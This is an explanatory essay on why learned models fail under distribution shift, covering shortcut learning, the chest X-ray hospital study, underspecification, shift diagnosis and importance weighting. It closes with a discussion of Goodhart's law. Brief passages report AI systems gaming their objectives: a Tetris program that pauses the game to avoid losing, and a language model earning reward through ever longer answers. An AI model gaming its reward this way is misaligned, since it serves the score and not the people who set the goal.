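# Why learned models fail on new data and whether interpretability helps

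## How a model that passes its tests can fail on new data

Machine learning fits a rule to examples instead of having a person write the rule by hand. In supervised learning, the branch behind most applied prediction, each example pairs inputs (a patient's age and blood pressure, or the pixels of a photograph) with a recorded outcome (the diagnosis, or the animal in the picture). A learning algorithm searches a family of functions for one whose predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. That function, called a model or predictor, takes new inputs and returns a predicted outcome.

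A model can match its training examples perfectly by memorising them, so developers split the data at random, fit the model to one part (the training set) and measure its errors on the other (the test set). On the standard account, which Räz (2024) sets out in *ML interpretability*, a model generalises well if it predicts well on samples that were not used to build it but come from the same distribution, meaning the same population and circumstances. The random split makes the test set a second sample from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a kind of contract. It covers the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution, but not on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, such as the patients of another hospital, next year's loan applicants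 or images from a new camera.

A good test score is still some evidence about performance elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that across many image models and several kinds of new data, the models that scored higher on familiar data also scored higher on unfamiliar data. This helps with ranking models, but much less with predicting how well any of them will do. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every model was more than 10% less accurate on a second collection made in the same way a decade later. The ranking can also be unreliable. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the two scores on a set of tissue images, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the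 correlation broke down when models fitted noisy labels exactly and the training images contained a misleading colour cue.

### Kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs, y for the outcome and f for the model. The model's expected error is

Σₓ P(x) · Σᵧ P(y | x) · loss(y, f(x)),

where P(x) is how often the inputs x turn up, P(y | x) is how often the outcome y goes with them, and the loss is the cost of predicting f(x) when the truth is y. Training fixes f. The two probabilities belong to the world, and if either changes, so does the error. Any such difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Cosma Shalizi's lecture notes at Carnegie Mellon University on why data-mining projects fail separate three kinds.

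Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a courier firm fits a straight line to travel time against distance, using city trips of up to five kilometres, and then takes on deliveries thirty kilometres away. Longer trips use faster roads, so the true relation is a curve that flattens out. The curve has not changed, but the line approximates it only over the distances in the firm's data, so it will overestimate travel times for the long trips. Covariate shift would not harm a model that had P(y | x) right everywhere, but most models have it right only near their training data.

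Label shift, which the lecture notes call class balance shift, is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y), while cases of each outcome look the same as before. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever, compared with 20% of patients whose cough has another cause. In January, half of the coughing patients at a clinic have flu, and a feverish one has it with probability 80%. In July, only 5% of coughing patients have flu. Fever is still just as common among flu patients, but the probability that a feverish patient has flu is now about 17%, so a model fitted in January will raise many false alarms. Differences this large occur in practice. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from iCAD.

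Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Shalizi's example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of influenza from people's search queries. It stopped working because a given volume of searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of flu. (Label shift also alters P(y | x), as the July clinic shows, but only through the base rate, which makes it easier to correct.) In medicine, concept shift often comes from differences in labelling. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro et al., 2020) points out that health centres may use slightly different grading scales, or annotators with different levels of expertise, so that the same image would receive different labels in different places. The paper also describes cases where the disease itself shows up differently in the body from one population to another. Neither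 kind of shift can be corrected without further assumptions about what changed.

Real events seldom fit neatly into one of these categories, so working out which shift has occurred is a separate task. The University of Michigan paused the alerts of a widely used sepsis model in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a changed mix of patients as one possible explanation, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

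### The scanner mark

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease that half of its patients have, and the model has two inputs. The first is a clinical sign that agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases at every hospital, because the disease causes it. The second is a mark that one of the hospital's scanners prints in the corner of the image. The mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases at this hospital, because staff use that scanner for patients they already suspect have the disease. At other hospitals, the mark is unrelated to the disease and agrees with the diagnosis in 50% of cases.

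On held-out patients from the training hospital, a rule that uses the mark scores 95% and a rule that uses the sign scores 80%. A developer who chooses by test score will choose the mark rule. At any other hospital, the mark rule scores 50% and the sign rule still scores 80%. A larger test set from the training hospital would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

A model with access to both inputs gives the same yes-or-no answers as the mark rule alone, at least if the two inputs err independently of each other. The mark shifts the odds of disease by a factor of 19 (95 to 5) and the sign by a factor of 4 (80 to 20), so the model follows the mark whenever they conflict. The model is also overconfident at a new hospital. When the inputs conflict, it assigns its answer a probability of 83%, which matches its accuracy at the training hospital. At a new hospital, they conflict in half of all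 cases, and the model is right in only 20% of those. When they agree, it assigns a probability of 99% but is right 80% of the time.

The mark rule makes fewer errors than the sign rule as long as the mark agrees with the diagnosis in more than 80% of the cases the model will be used on.

The disease is the same at the hospitals in this example, but moving between them is a concept shift for a model whose inputs include the mark, because P(y | x) changes. Nothing changes for a model whose only input is the sign. Zhang and colleagues generalize this to domains, meaning sources of data such as a hospital or a year. They assume that an image comes from core factors, which determine the label, and non-core factors, such as background or pose. They also assume that the relation between core factors and label is the same in every domain, while the correlation between core and non-core factors varies.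 That variation alone can change the relation between image and label.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this pattern its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fails on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule would still work. They demonstrated this by training a small neural network (a model made of layers of simple numerical units, whose connection strengths are adjusted during training) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved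 the shapes to other positions, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. Counting white pixels would also have passed the original test, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

Training can favour the wrong rule because it ordinarily minimises average error on the training data, and that average does not distinguish patterns that will last from those that will not. The usual training methods also favour simple functions, and the most common loss function does little to make a network learn from further evidence once it has one good predictor. Location was easier to fit than shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that a larger dataset rarely removes the opportunity to learn the wrong rule, because it usually contains the same regularities as the smaller one. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, even in a large collection.

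Many examples come from medicine. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes models that "detect" a collapsed lung from the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. Its other examples are ink circles and rulers around skin lesions that a dermatologist already found suspicious, measuring marks on ultrasound images, and motion blur in brain scans, which can come from the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Shalizi describes a student project that classified biopsy samples extremely well but failed on new ones. The pathologists had photographed the healthy samples under light from the left and the diseased samples under light from the right.

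*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers often call a correlation spurious when it fails to generalise, but that every correlation would be spurious if a non-spurious one had to hold under every possible distribution. So whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on where someone means to use the model. The scanner mark, for example, is a sound predictor for a hospital that will never change its routine.

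### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The best-known real case closely resembles the scanner mark. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each network on X-rays of held-out patients from its own training source and on X-rays from outside hospitals. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

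| Training data | New patients, same source | Other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network performed significantly worse on the other hospital's images than on its own, and the joint network performed significantly worse on Indiana's. The other two of the five comparisons, both at Indiana, also showed drops, but these could be due to chance. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so every figure in the Indiana column has a wide margin of error.

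The joint network scored 0.931 largely because it could tell the hospitals apart, not because its training data were more varied. On Mount Sinai patients alone it scored 0.805, and on NIH patients alone 0.733, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. To check how much knowing the hospital could help, Zech and colleagues built a trivial model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. That network relied partly on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

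To isolate the cause, the researchers built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every group, but the rate at each hospital varied. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. As a patient's hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network's score on new patients from the two hospitals rose, and the gap between that score and its score at Indiana widened.

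There is little doubt that the apparent gain did not carry over to Indiana. It is less certain that the imbalance made the network worse there in absolute terms, since the margins of error around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, and in the natural data the joint network had the highest Indiana score of the three. The main effect of pooling the hospitals was to make the test a poor predictor of performance at a new hospital. Other differences between the datasets could also have affected the scores. Every Indiana image came from an outpatient, while most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling method for Mount Sinai also counted cases as positive more readily.

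The networks in that study are old, and newer ones do better but still have the problem. Pathologists now use foundation models, large networks that developers train on a broad range of tissue images and then reuse for many tasks. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) reports that twelve of these models consistently beat an older type of network on altered images and new domains, though making models larger than a medium size helped little. But de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that all ten models they tested strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and that the models' errors tended to come from confusing an image with others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be identified with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the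 ten.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, also used engineered cohorts, testing six such models on four cancer datasets. They raised the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data in steps from none to complete, and kept the test data free of it. Accuracy fell as the correlation rose, but the size of the drop varied widely. On one breast cancer dataset, two of the models lost little accuracy even at high correlations.

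### Failures without a winning shortcut

In the scanner example, the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule on the test, but a model can also fail when the two score the same. If the mark's agreement at the training hospital were 80% instead of 95%, both rules would score 80%. The test could not distinguish them, and which one the training produces might depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases like this, where the same procedure can produce many models that have equal test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

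"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compares models that were identical except for the random numbers used in training. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of them were equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras but gave markedly different probabilities on the new one. The finding is encouraging in one respect, because it means that a model can be more robust without being less accurate on the standard test.

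Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, took eight ways of turning a brain scan into a list of numbers, most of them neural networks, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the type of MRI scan from those numbers. It could do so within each collection that held several types, but it usually failed when trained on all collections but one and tested on the last. Using four standard methods to remove information about where each scan came from never improved the transfer. The direction that separated the scan types differed between collections, so the classifier had no common rule to find. Two networks with broad pretraining on many organs did transfer, but the two brain-specific foundation models did no better than an untrained network.

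### When someone pushes on the score

Optimising against a proxy is a second cause of the same failure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, arrests for violence, which appear in court data, stand in for acts of violence. The proxy tracks the target closely enough in the training data. But when people or programs try to raise the proxy, they select cases where it no longer tracks the target, and so produce the shifted data themselves. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was meant to learn Tetris but instead paused the game to avoid ever losing. In the scanner example, a clinic that earned money for every patient the model flagged could send everyone through the scanner that prints the mark. The mark would then agree with the diagnosis in half of all cases at the training hospital too.

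### Interpretability and causal grounding

Many people hope that a model they can understand will be less prone to such failures, but "interpretability" has several meanings. One is that the model is readable, so a person can follow its whole calculation. In a linear model, for instance, each input has a weight, which is how much the output changes when that input rises by one unit. Räz notes that models become less readable as the number of inputs grows.

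Interpretability can also mean post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an opaque model's output after training. Zech and colleagues noticed the metal token by using one such method, a heatmap that colours the regions of an X-ray that contributed most to the model's answer. They still called the available methods inexact.

Lastly, mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal quantities represent and how later layers use them. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that such tools show promise when the misleading pattern is simple but often fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and that detecting spurious correlations remains a significant challenge.

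A model has causal grounding if the patterns it uses are connected to the outcome by a mechanism that also operates where people will use the model. The connection may run from input to outcome, as from smoking to lung cancer, or from outcome to input, as from a disease to its clinical sign. Causal grounding is different from each of the above. Räz makes a related distinction between understanding a model and using it to understand the world, and addresses only the first.

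Whether people can follow a model's calculation doesn't determine whether the model works on new data. Take a scorecard that gives two points for the scanner mark and one for the clinical sign, and predicts disease at two points or more. It is easy to follow, but it predicts disease exactly when the mark is present, so it is right only half the time at a new hospital. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Yet it is no easier to follow than the network that did. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result without assuming anything about whether people can follow the model's calculation. Under their assumptions, a model that depends only on the core factors and minimises training error also minimises error in a new domain, provided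 the new domain contains no core factors that were missing from training.

There is less field evidence on this point, but in the breast-mass study, a model built to be interpretable still performed worse at the new institutions. The study attributes the drop to differences in the data, because all the models it compared suffered similar effects.

If a model is readable, a doctor who sees that it adds two points for a scanner mark can remove them, provided she knows how the hospital assigns its scanners. Doctors don't always know this. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with their colours inverted. A network could tell the two departments apart without error, and Zech and colleagues discovered why only when they went through the images by hand.

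## Finding out what differs between the training data and the data in use

When a model does worse in a new place, the remedy depends on what has changed. If only the mix of cases is different, giving some training records more weight may be enough. If the relation between inputs and outcome is different, the developer usually needs new data or a new input. Testing the model again on held-out training data won't reveal either change.

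Diagnosing the failure requires a sample of data from where the model is used. The new inputs are available immediately, but outcomes can take time. A lender, for example, waits months to learn who repays. Developers therefore first compare the new inputs with the training inputs, then obtain outcomes for some of the new cases, and then work out how much of the lost accuracy each kind of change explains.

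### Comparing the inputs

With tabular data (rows of cases and columns of inputs), people usually check how far the averages have moved, according to *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022). This check can miss a change in every value. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) give the example of one dataset split evenly between −1 and +1 and another split evenly between −2 and +2, both of which average zero.

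A two-sample test compares the whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, takes each possible value, computes the share of each sample at or below it, and records the largest difference between the two shares. In the example, this difference is 50 percentage points. The analyst calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large between two samples from the same population. With fifty inputs, a few will look different by chance, so a common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of inputs.

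Testing each input separately misses changes in how the inputs are related. For example, two hospitals may have the same shares of smokers and elderly patients, but the smokers may be mostly elderly at one and mostly young at the other. A domain classifier can detect such a difference. The analyst labels every training record 0 and every new record 1, trains a classifier on half of the pooled records, and checks whether it predicts the source of the other half more accurately than chance.

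*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such methods on small images of digits and objects altered in many ways. Running the tests on the model's predicted probabilities instead of the pixels worked best overall. This approach detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000, compared with 21% and 67% for the domain classifier. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift but only 54% of the small ones.

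A detectable shift may still be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which does not harm the classifier. The tests also detected a clear shift in photographs of objects taken from new angles, but the classifier was as accurate on them as before. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners who check for shifts after deployment detect them easily but struggle to distinguish technical failures from benign changes.

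Comparing inputs can also miss a change that matters, which is worse than a false alarm. It can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs themselves look the same as before.

### Obtaining outcomes for new cases

Rabanser and colleagues suggest telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by labeling the records that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then checking whether the model gets them right. In their experiments, this took roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling every new image would. However, these records are the least like the training data, so the model will often be less accurate on them than on the new data as a whole. To measure the overall loss of accuracy, a developer needs outcomes for a random sample of new cases.

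Some methods estimate the loss without new outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues reweight the training records so that each input, and the model's predictions, have the same distribution as in the new data (in ten bins each), while keeping the weights as even as possible. They then use the model's error on the reweighted records as the estimate. They report that it comes 30–70% closer to the true error than earlier methods do. The method assumes that a single model could do well on both datasets. They state that if the old and new relations between inputs and outcomes are incompatible, no reweighting method can be expected to give an accurate estimate.

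### Splitting the loss of accuracy

Suppose 80% of the people in the training data are young and 20% are old, and the model is wrong about 10% of the young and 30% of the old. When the model is in use, half of the people are old, and it is wrong about 40% of the old.

| | Young: share, error | Old: share, error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80%, 10% | 20%, 30% | 14% |
| New mix, training errors | 50%, 10% | 50%, 30% | 20% |
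| In use | 50%, 10% | 50%, 40% | 25% |

The middle row describes an imaginary population with the new mix of ages but the old relation between inputs and outcome. The new mix raises the error by six points from the top row to the middle row, and the changed relation raises it by another five from the middle row to the bottom row. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives this two-step split in general form.

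The developer can estimate the six-point loss from the new mix of ages without any new outcomes, but needs new outcomes to estimate the five-point loss. With outcomes for 100 young and 100 old people in the new place, the total loss of eleven points would have a 95% margin of error of almost six points either way, so the developer could establish that the model had got worse. But the five-point loss would have the same margin, so the developer couldn't rule out that the relation had stayed the same. With 1,000 outcomes in total, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points.

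The split also depends on which change comes first. If the relation changes first, while 80% of people are still young, the error rises by only two points, from 14% to 16%, and the change of mix then adds nine. The order matters because only old people became harder to predict, and the change of mix increases their share.

There is a further difficulty when the new data contain inputs that never occurred in training: nobody knows what the model's error on them would have been under the old relation, so the middle row has a gap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that both datasets contain. Write p(x) and q(x) for how common the inputs x are in training and in use, and r₀(x) and r₁(x) for the model's average error on them under the old and new relations. Cai and colleagues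 define a shared mix s(x), which is large only where p(x) and q(x) both are:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The increase in error is then

(S[r₀] − P[r₀]) + S[r₁ − r₀] + (Q[r₁] − S[r₁]),

where P, S and Q are averages over the training mix, the shared mix and the mix in use. The opening term is large when hard cases that the model already met in training have become more common. The middle term is the effect of the changed relation. The last is large when the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

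A domain classifier supplies the weights for these averages. If it was trained on equal numbers of training and new records, each training record is weighted in proportion to its predicted probability of coming from the new data, and each new record in proportion to its predicted probability of coming from the training data. The records in each dataset that look most like the other dataset therefore get the most weight.

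In the example, the shared mix is 68% young and 32% old, and the three terms come to 2.3, 3.2 and 5.5 points. The changed relation now accounts for 3.2 points instead of 5, because the shared mix contains fewer old people than the mix in use. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses a different rule, the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the steps. The Shapley values here would be 7.5 points for the mix and 3.5 for the relation. All these splits are defensible, and in each the mix accounts for more of the damage. An analyst should report which split she used and shouldn't rely much on a difference of a point or two.

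Cai and colleagues tested whether the terms of the decomposition indicate the right remedy, using census data and a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained one version on data from West Virginia, without education level as an input. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They trained another version only on people aged 25 or under, and its loss of accuracy on the general population came mainly from cases absent from the training data. Adding new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers had created the problem in each case,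 so they knew the cause in advance.

The same paper also explains why a method called DANN was no more accurate overall than ordinary training on satellite images from later years. DANN trains a neural network to represent old and new data so that a classifier can't tell them apart. This reduced the loss due to changed inputs but increased the loss due to a changed relation between the network's representation and the label.

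### Reweighting the training data

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. Each training record gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

how common its inputs are in use divided by how common they are in training, as in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). (The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University print the fraction upside down.) In the example, a young person's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an old person's 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error on the training data is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%.

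That is the middle row of the table, and weighting by age can't go beyond it. Every outcome in the weighted data still comes from the training population, where the model was wrong about 30% of old people, so the data don't reflect the rise to 40%. Refitting the model on the weighted records has the same limit, because the model still learns the relation between inputs and outcomes in the training population. Each old person now counts four times as much as each young one, which helps if fitting the young had made the original model less accurate for the old, but not if the model already predicts both groups as well as the inputs allow.

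Even for the first part, weighting requires the training data and the data in use to overlap. A useful measure of overlap is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. With 1,000 training records, the weights above give 640. If only ten of the 1,000 people were old, each would get a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. One wrong label among those ten would move the estimated error by five points, and if none of the 1,000 were old, weighting could not help.

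Overlap gets rarer as inputs are added. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the example of a billion records spread evenly over the range of every input. The number of records in the middle 1% of every input's range is ten million with one input, ten with four, and almost certainly zero with ten. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting a subset of the inputs before computing weights. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the known guarantees require the squared weights to have a finite average, but in practice they often don't.

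A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns 0.625 and 2.5 into 0.79 and 1.58, so an old person counts twice as much as a young one instead of four times as much. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and keeping the variance low.

However, a large effective sample size does not prove that the weights are right. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two sets of weights as the overlap between populations decreases. The effective sample size of the better weights fell from 828 to 134. The other weights came from a model that failed to detect the shift. Their effective sample size fell only from 899 to 644 because they corrected too little, and the bias of the resulting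 estimates was four to seven times larger.

### How often the relation changes

Weighting would help a lot if most real shifts were changes in the mix. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether they are, using WhyShift, a collection of five tabular datasets they built from US census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from another. They ran 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and applied the decomposition of Cai and colleagues to the losses of XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

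In 169 pairs of places or years, accuracy fell by more than eight points. The paper says that about 80% of these pairs suffered mainly from concept shift. Its more detailed count is that the changed relation caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The researchers also picked seven examples to show the range:

| Prediction | Trained on → used on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed relation |
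|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Changed address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

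The researchers made the last example by resampling Californians because changes in the mix were prominent in only one of their natural settings, the comparison across years.

The August 2025 revision of the study, renamed *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. In it, concept shift is still the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

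This is good evidence that reweighting alone won't fix most tabular models that fail badly after a move. It is weaker evidence of how often models fail, since the 169 pairs are those with large losses, and the data include no medical records. The result also depends on which inputs the datasets contain, and the income data have only nine. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain much of the concept shift. In the West Virginia employment example, the relation between inputs and employment seemed to differ between the states until the model had education as an input. Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

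### Inputs that go missing

Sometimes the input itself disappears, because a sensor breaks or a new hospital doesn't record it. The model still needs a value, so the software fills one in, often the training average for a number and the most common value for a category. If age group went missing in the example above, the software would record every old person as young.

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on 12 datasets with 24 models. It removed inputs from the test data, filled the gaps in this way, and measured the loss relative to each model's original score. On yes-or-no predictions with 40% of the inputs missing, LightGBM, another method based on many decision trees, lost 19% of its accuracy, and CatBoost, a similar method, lost about 10%. The neural network NODE lost only 3%, but it started among the least accurate models and still ranked 20th of the 24. Two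 language models adapted to tables lost about 4% each and ranked second and third, just ahead of CatBoost in fourth.

Performance tended to drop more when the missing inputs were more strongly correlated with the outcome. The sum of those correlations had a correlation of 0.74 with the drop. A developer can use the training data alone to estimate which missing inputs would reduce performance most, without looking inside the model. Models retrained without the missing inputs did better than models given filled-in values, so retraining is worth trying if the old data are still available.

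### Naming what changed

A decomposition shows how much accuracy a model lost because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, but it doesn't identify which inputs or people were involved. Interpretability can help identify them, though in the studies so far people could read the description of the shift, not the model. The models were mostly boosted trees and neural networks, which are hard to read.

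Liu and colleagues studied why an income model trained in California loses accuracy in Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place, weighted both towards the mix of people the two places share, and fitted a small decision tree to predict where the models disagreed. The tree predicted disagreement for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Reasoning that these jobs depend on communication and that most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish, the researchers added a census measure of English proficiency as an input, and the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same input did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota. In a second test, they added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data, and examples from the group the tree had identified helped more than examples chosen at random.

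The researchers call this case study a heuristic vignette, and the clue depended somewhat on the model. When they replaced XGBoost with a neural network, the tree's rule included age, sex, hours and education but not occupation, the variable that had suggested language.

Singh and colleagues developed a more formal procedure, called SHIFT. It tests whether performance has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, and then which inputs could explain the drop. They applied it to a model that predicts unexpected returns to hospital, which was trained at an academic hospital and moved to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. The most likely cause was the number of emergency department visits, which the researchers found had been computed differently in the two hospitals' data extracts.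 The right remedy was therefore to correct the data, not to retrain the model. After they did so, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in performance in any subgroup.

SHIFT was also used to repair a health insurance model trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only demographic inputs, raised the AUC to 0.748, but the margins of error overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain. The general retraining also made the model much worse for some people. In one subgroup, its AUC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 for the targeted update, although both figures have very wide margins of error.

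SHIFT lists an input as a possible explanation when the data don't rule it out, so a small dataset can produce a long list.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, object to subtracting one model from another, as WhyShift does, because the errors of both accumulate and the second has few records to learn from. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model fixed and learns a correction to its output from the new outcomes:

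new score = old score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

A penalty on the size of the δs sets most of them to zero, and the inputs with nonzero δs are those whose relation to the outcome has apparently changed. In tests where the researchers had altered this relation for known inputs, SGShift identified those inputs much more accurately than earlier methods. With real COVID-19 data, it indicated that respiratory failure had become less closely associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. This agrees with the medical literature, but nobody has a full list of the changes to check it against.

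Methods that don't use outcomes from the new data can identify less about what changed. *ShapShift* (2026) divides a change in the model's average prediction among interpretable subgroups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares how much each input contributes to predictions on old and new data, and in one comparison it traced the difference to citizenship and ancestry. Both methods show that the model is behaving differently, but this may be the correct response to a different population.

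Even when outcomes are known, the data alone aren't enough to determine what changed. Amoukou and colleagues point out that infinitely many transformations would turn the old data into the new, so any explanation must assume that something stayed the same. SHIFT and SGShift look for explanations that involve only a few inputs. That is plausible when one hospital computes a column differently, but less so when a model is moved to a different economy. Even when a method correctly identifies where the data differ, people still have to find out why. The tree found an occupational group, but the researchers had to think of language as the explanation. Similarly, someone had to read the extraction procedure to explain the column that SHIFT found. According to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, practitioners also divide their data by customer segment to locate a problem,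 then ask analysts who know the business what happened.

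## Choosing what to predict when others will optimise against the model

The models in Puerto Rico and Louisiana failed even though nobody was trying to mislead them. When a prediction decides who gets a loan or a welfare payment, people do try to mislead the model, and AI systems trained to earn a high score do something similar. A builder who expects this has to consider how the target and the inputs will change once someone is trying to raise the score.

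The usual warning is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The table below paraphrases the short definitions of them in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

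| Mechanism | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Applied case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains error, and choosing high scores also selects for favourable error | Health systems choosing patients by predicted cost |
| Extremal | The relation holds over the usual range but changes beyond it | A language model earning reward by writing ever longer answers |
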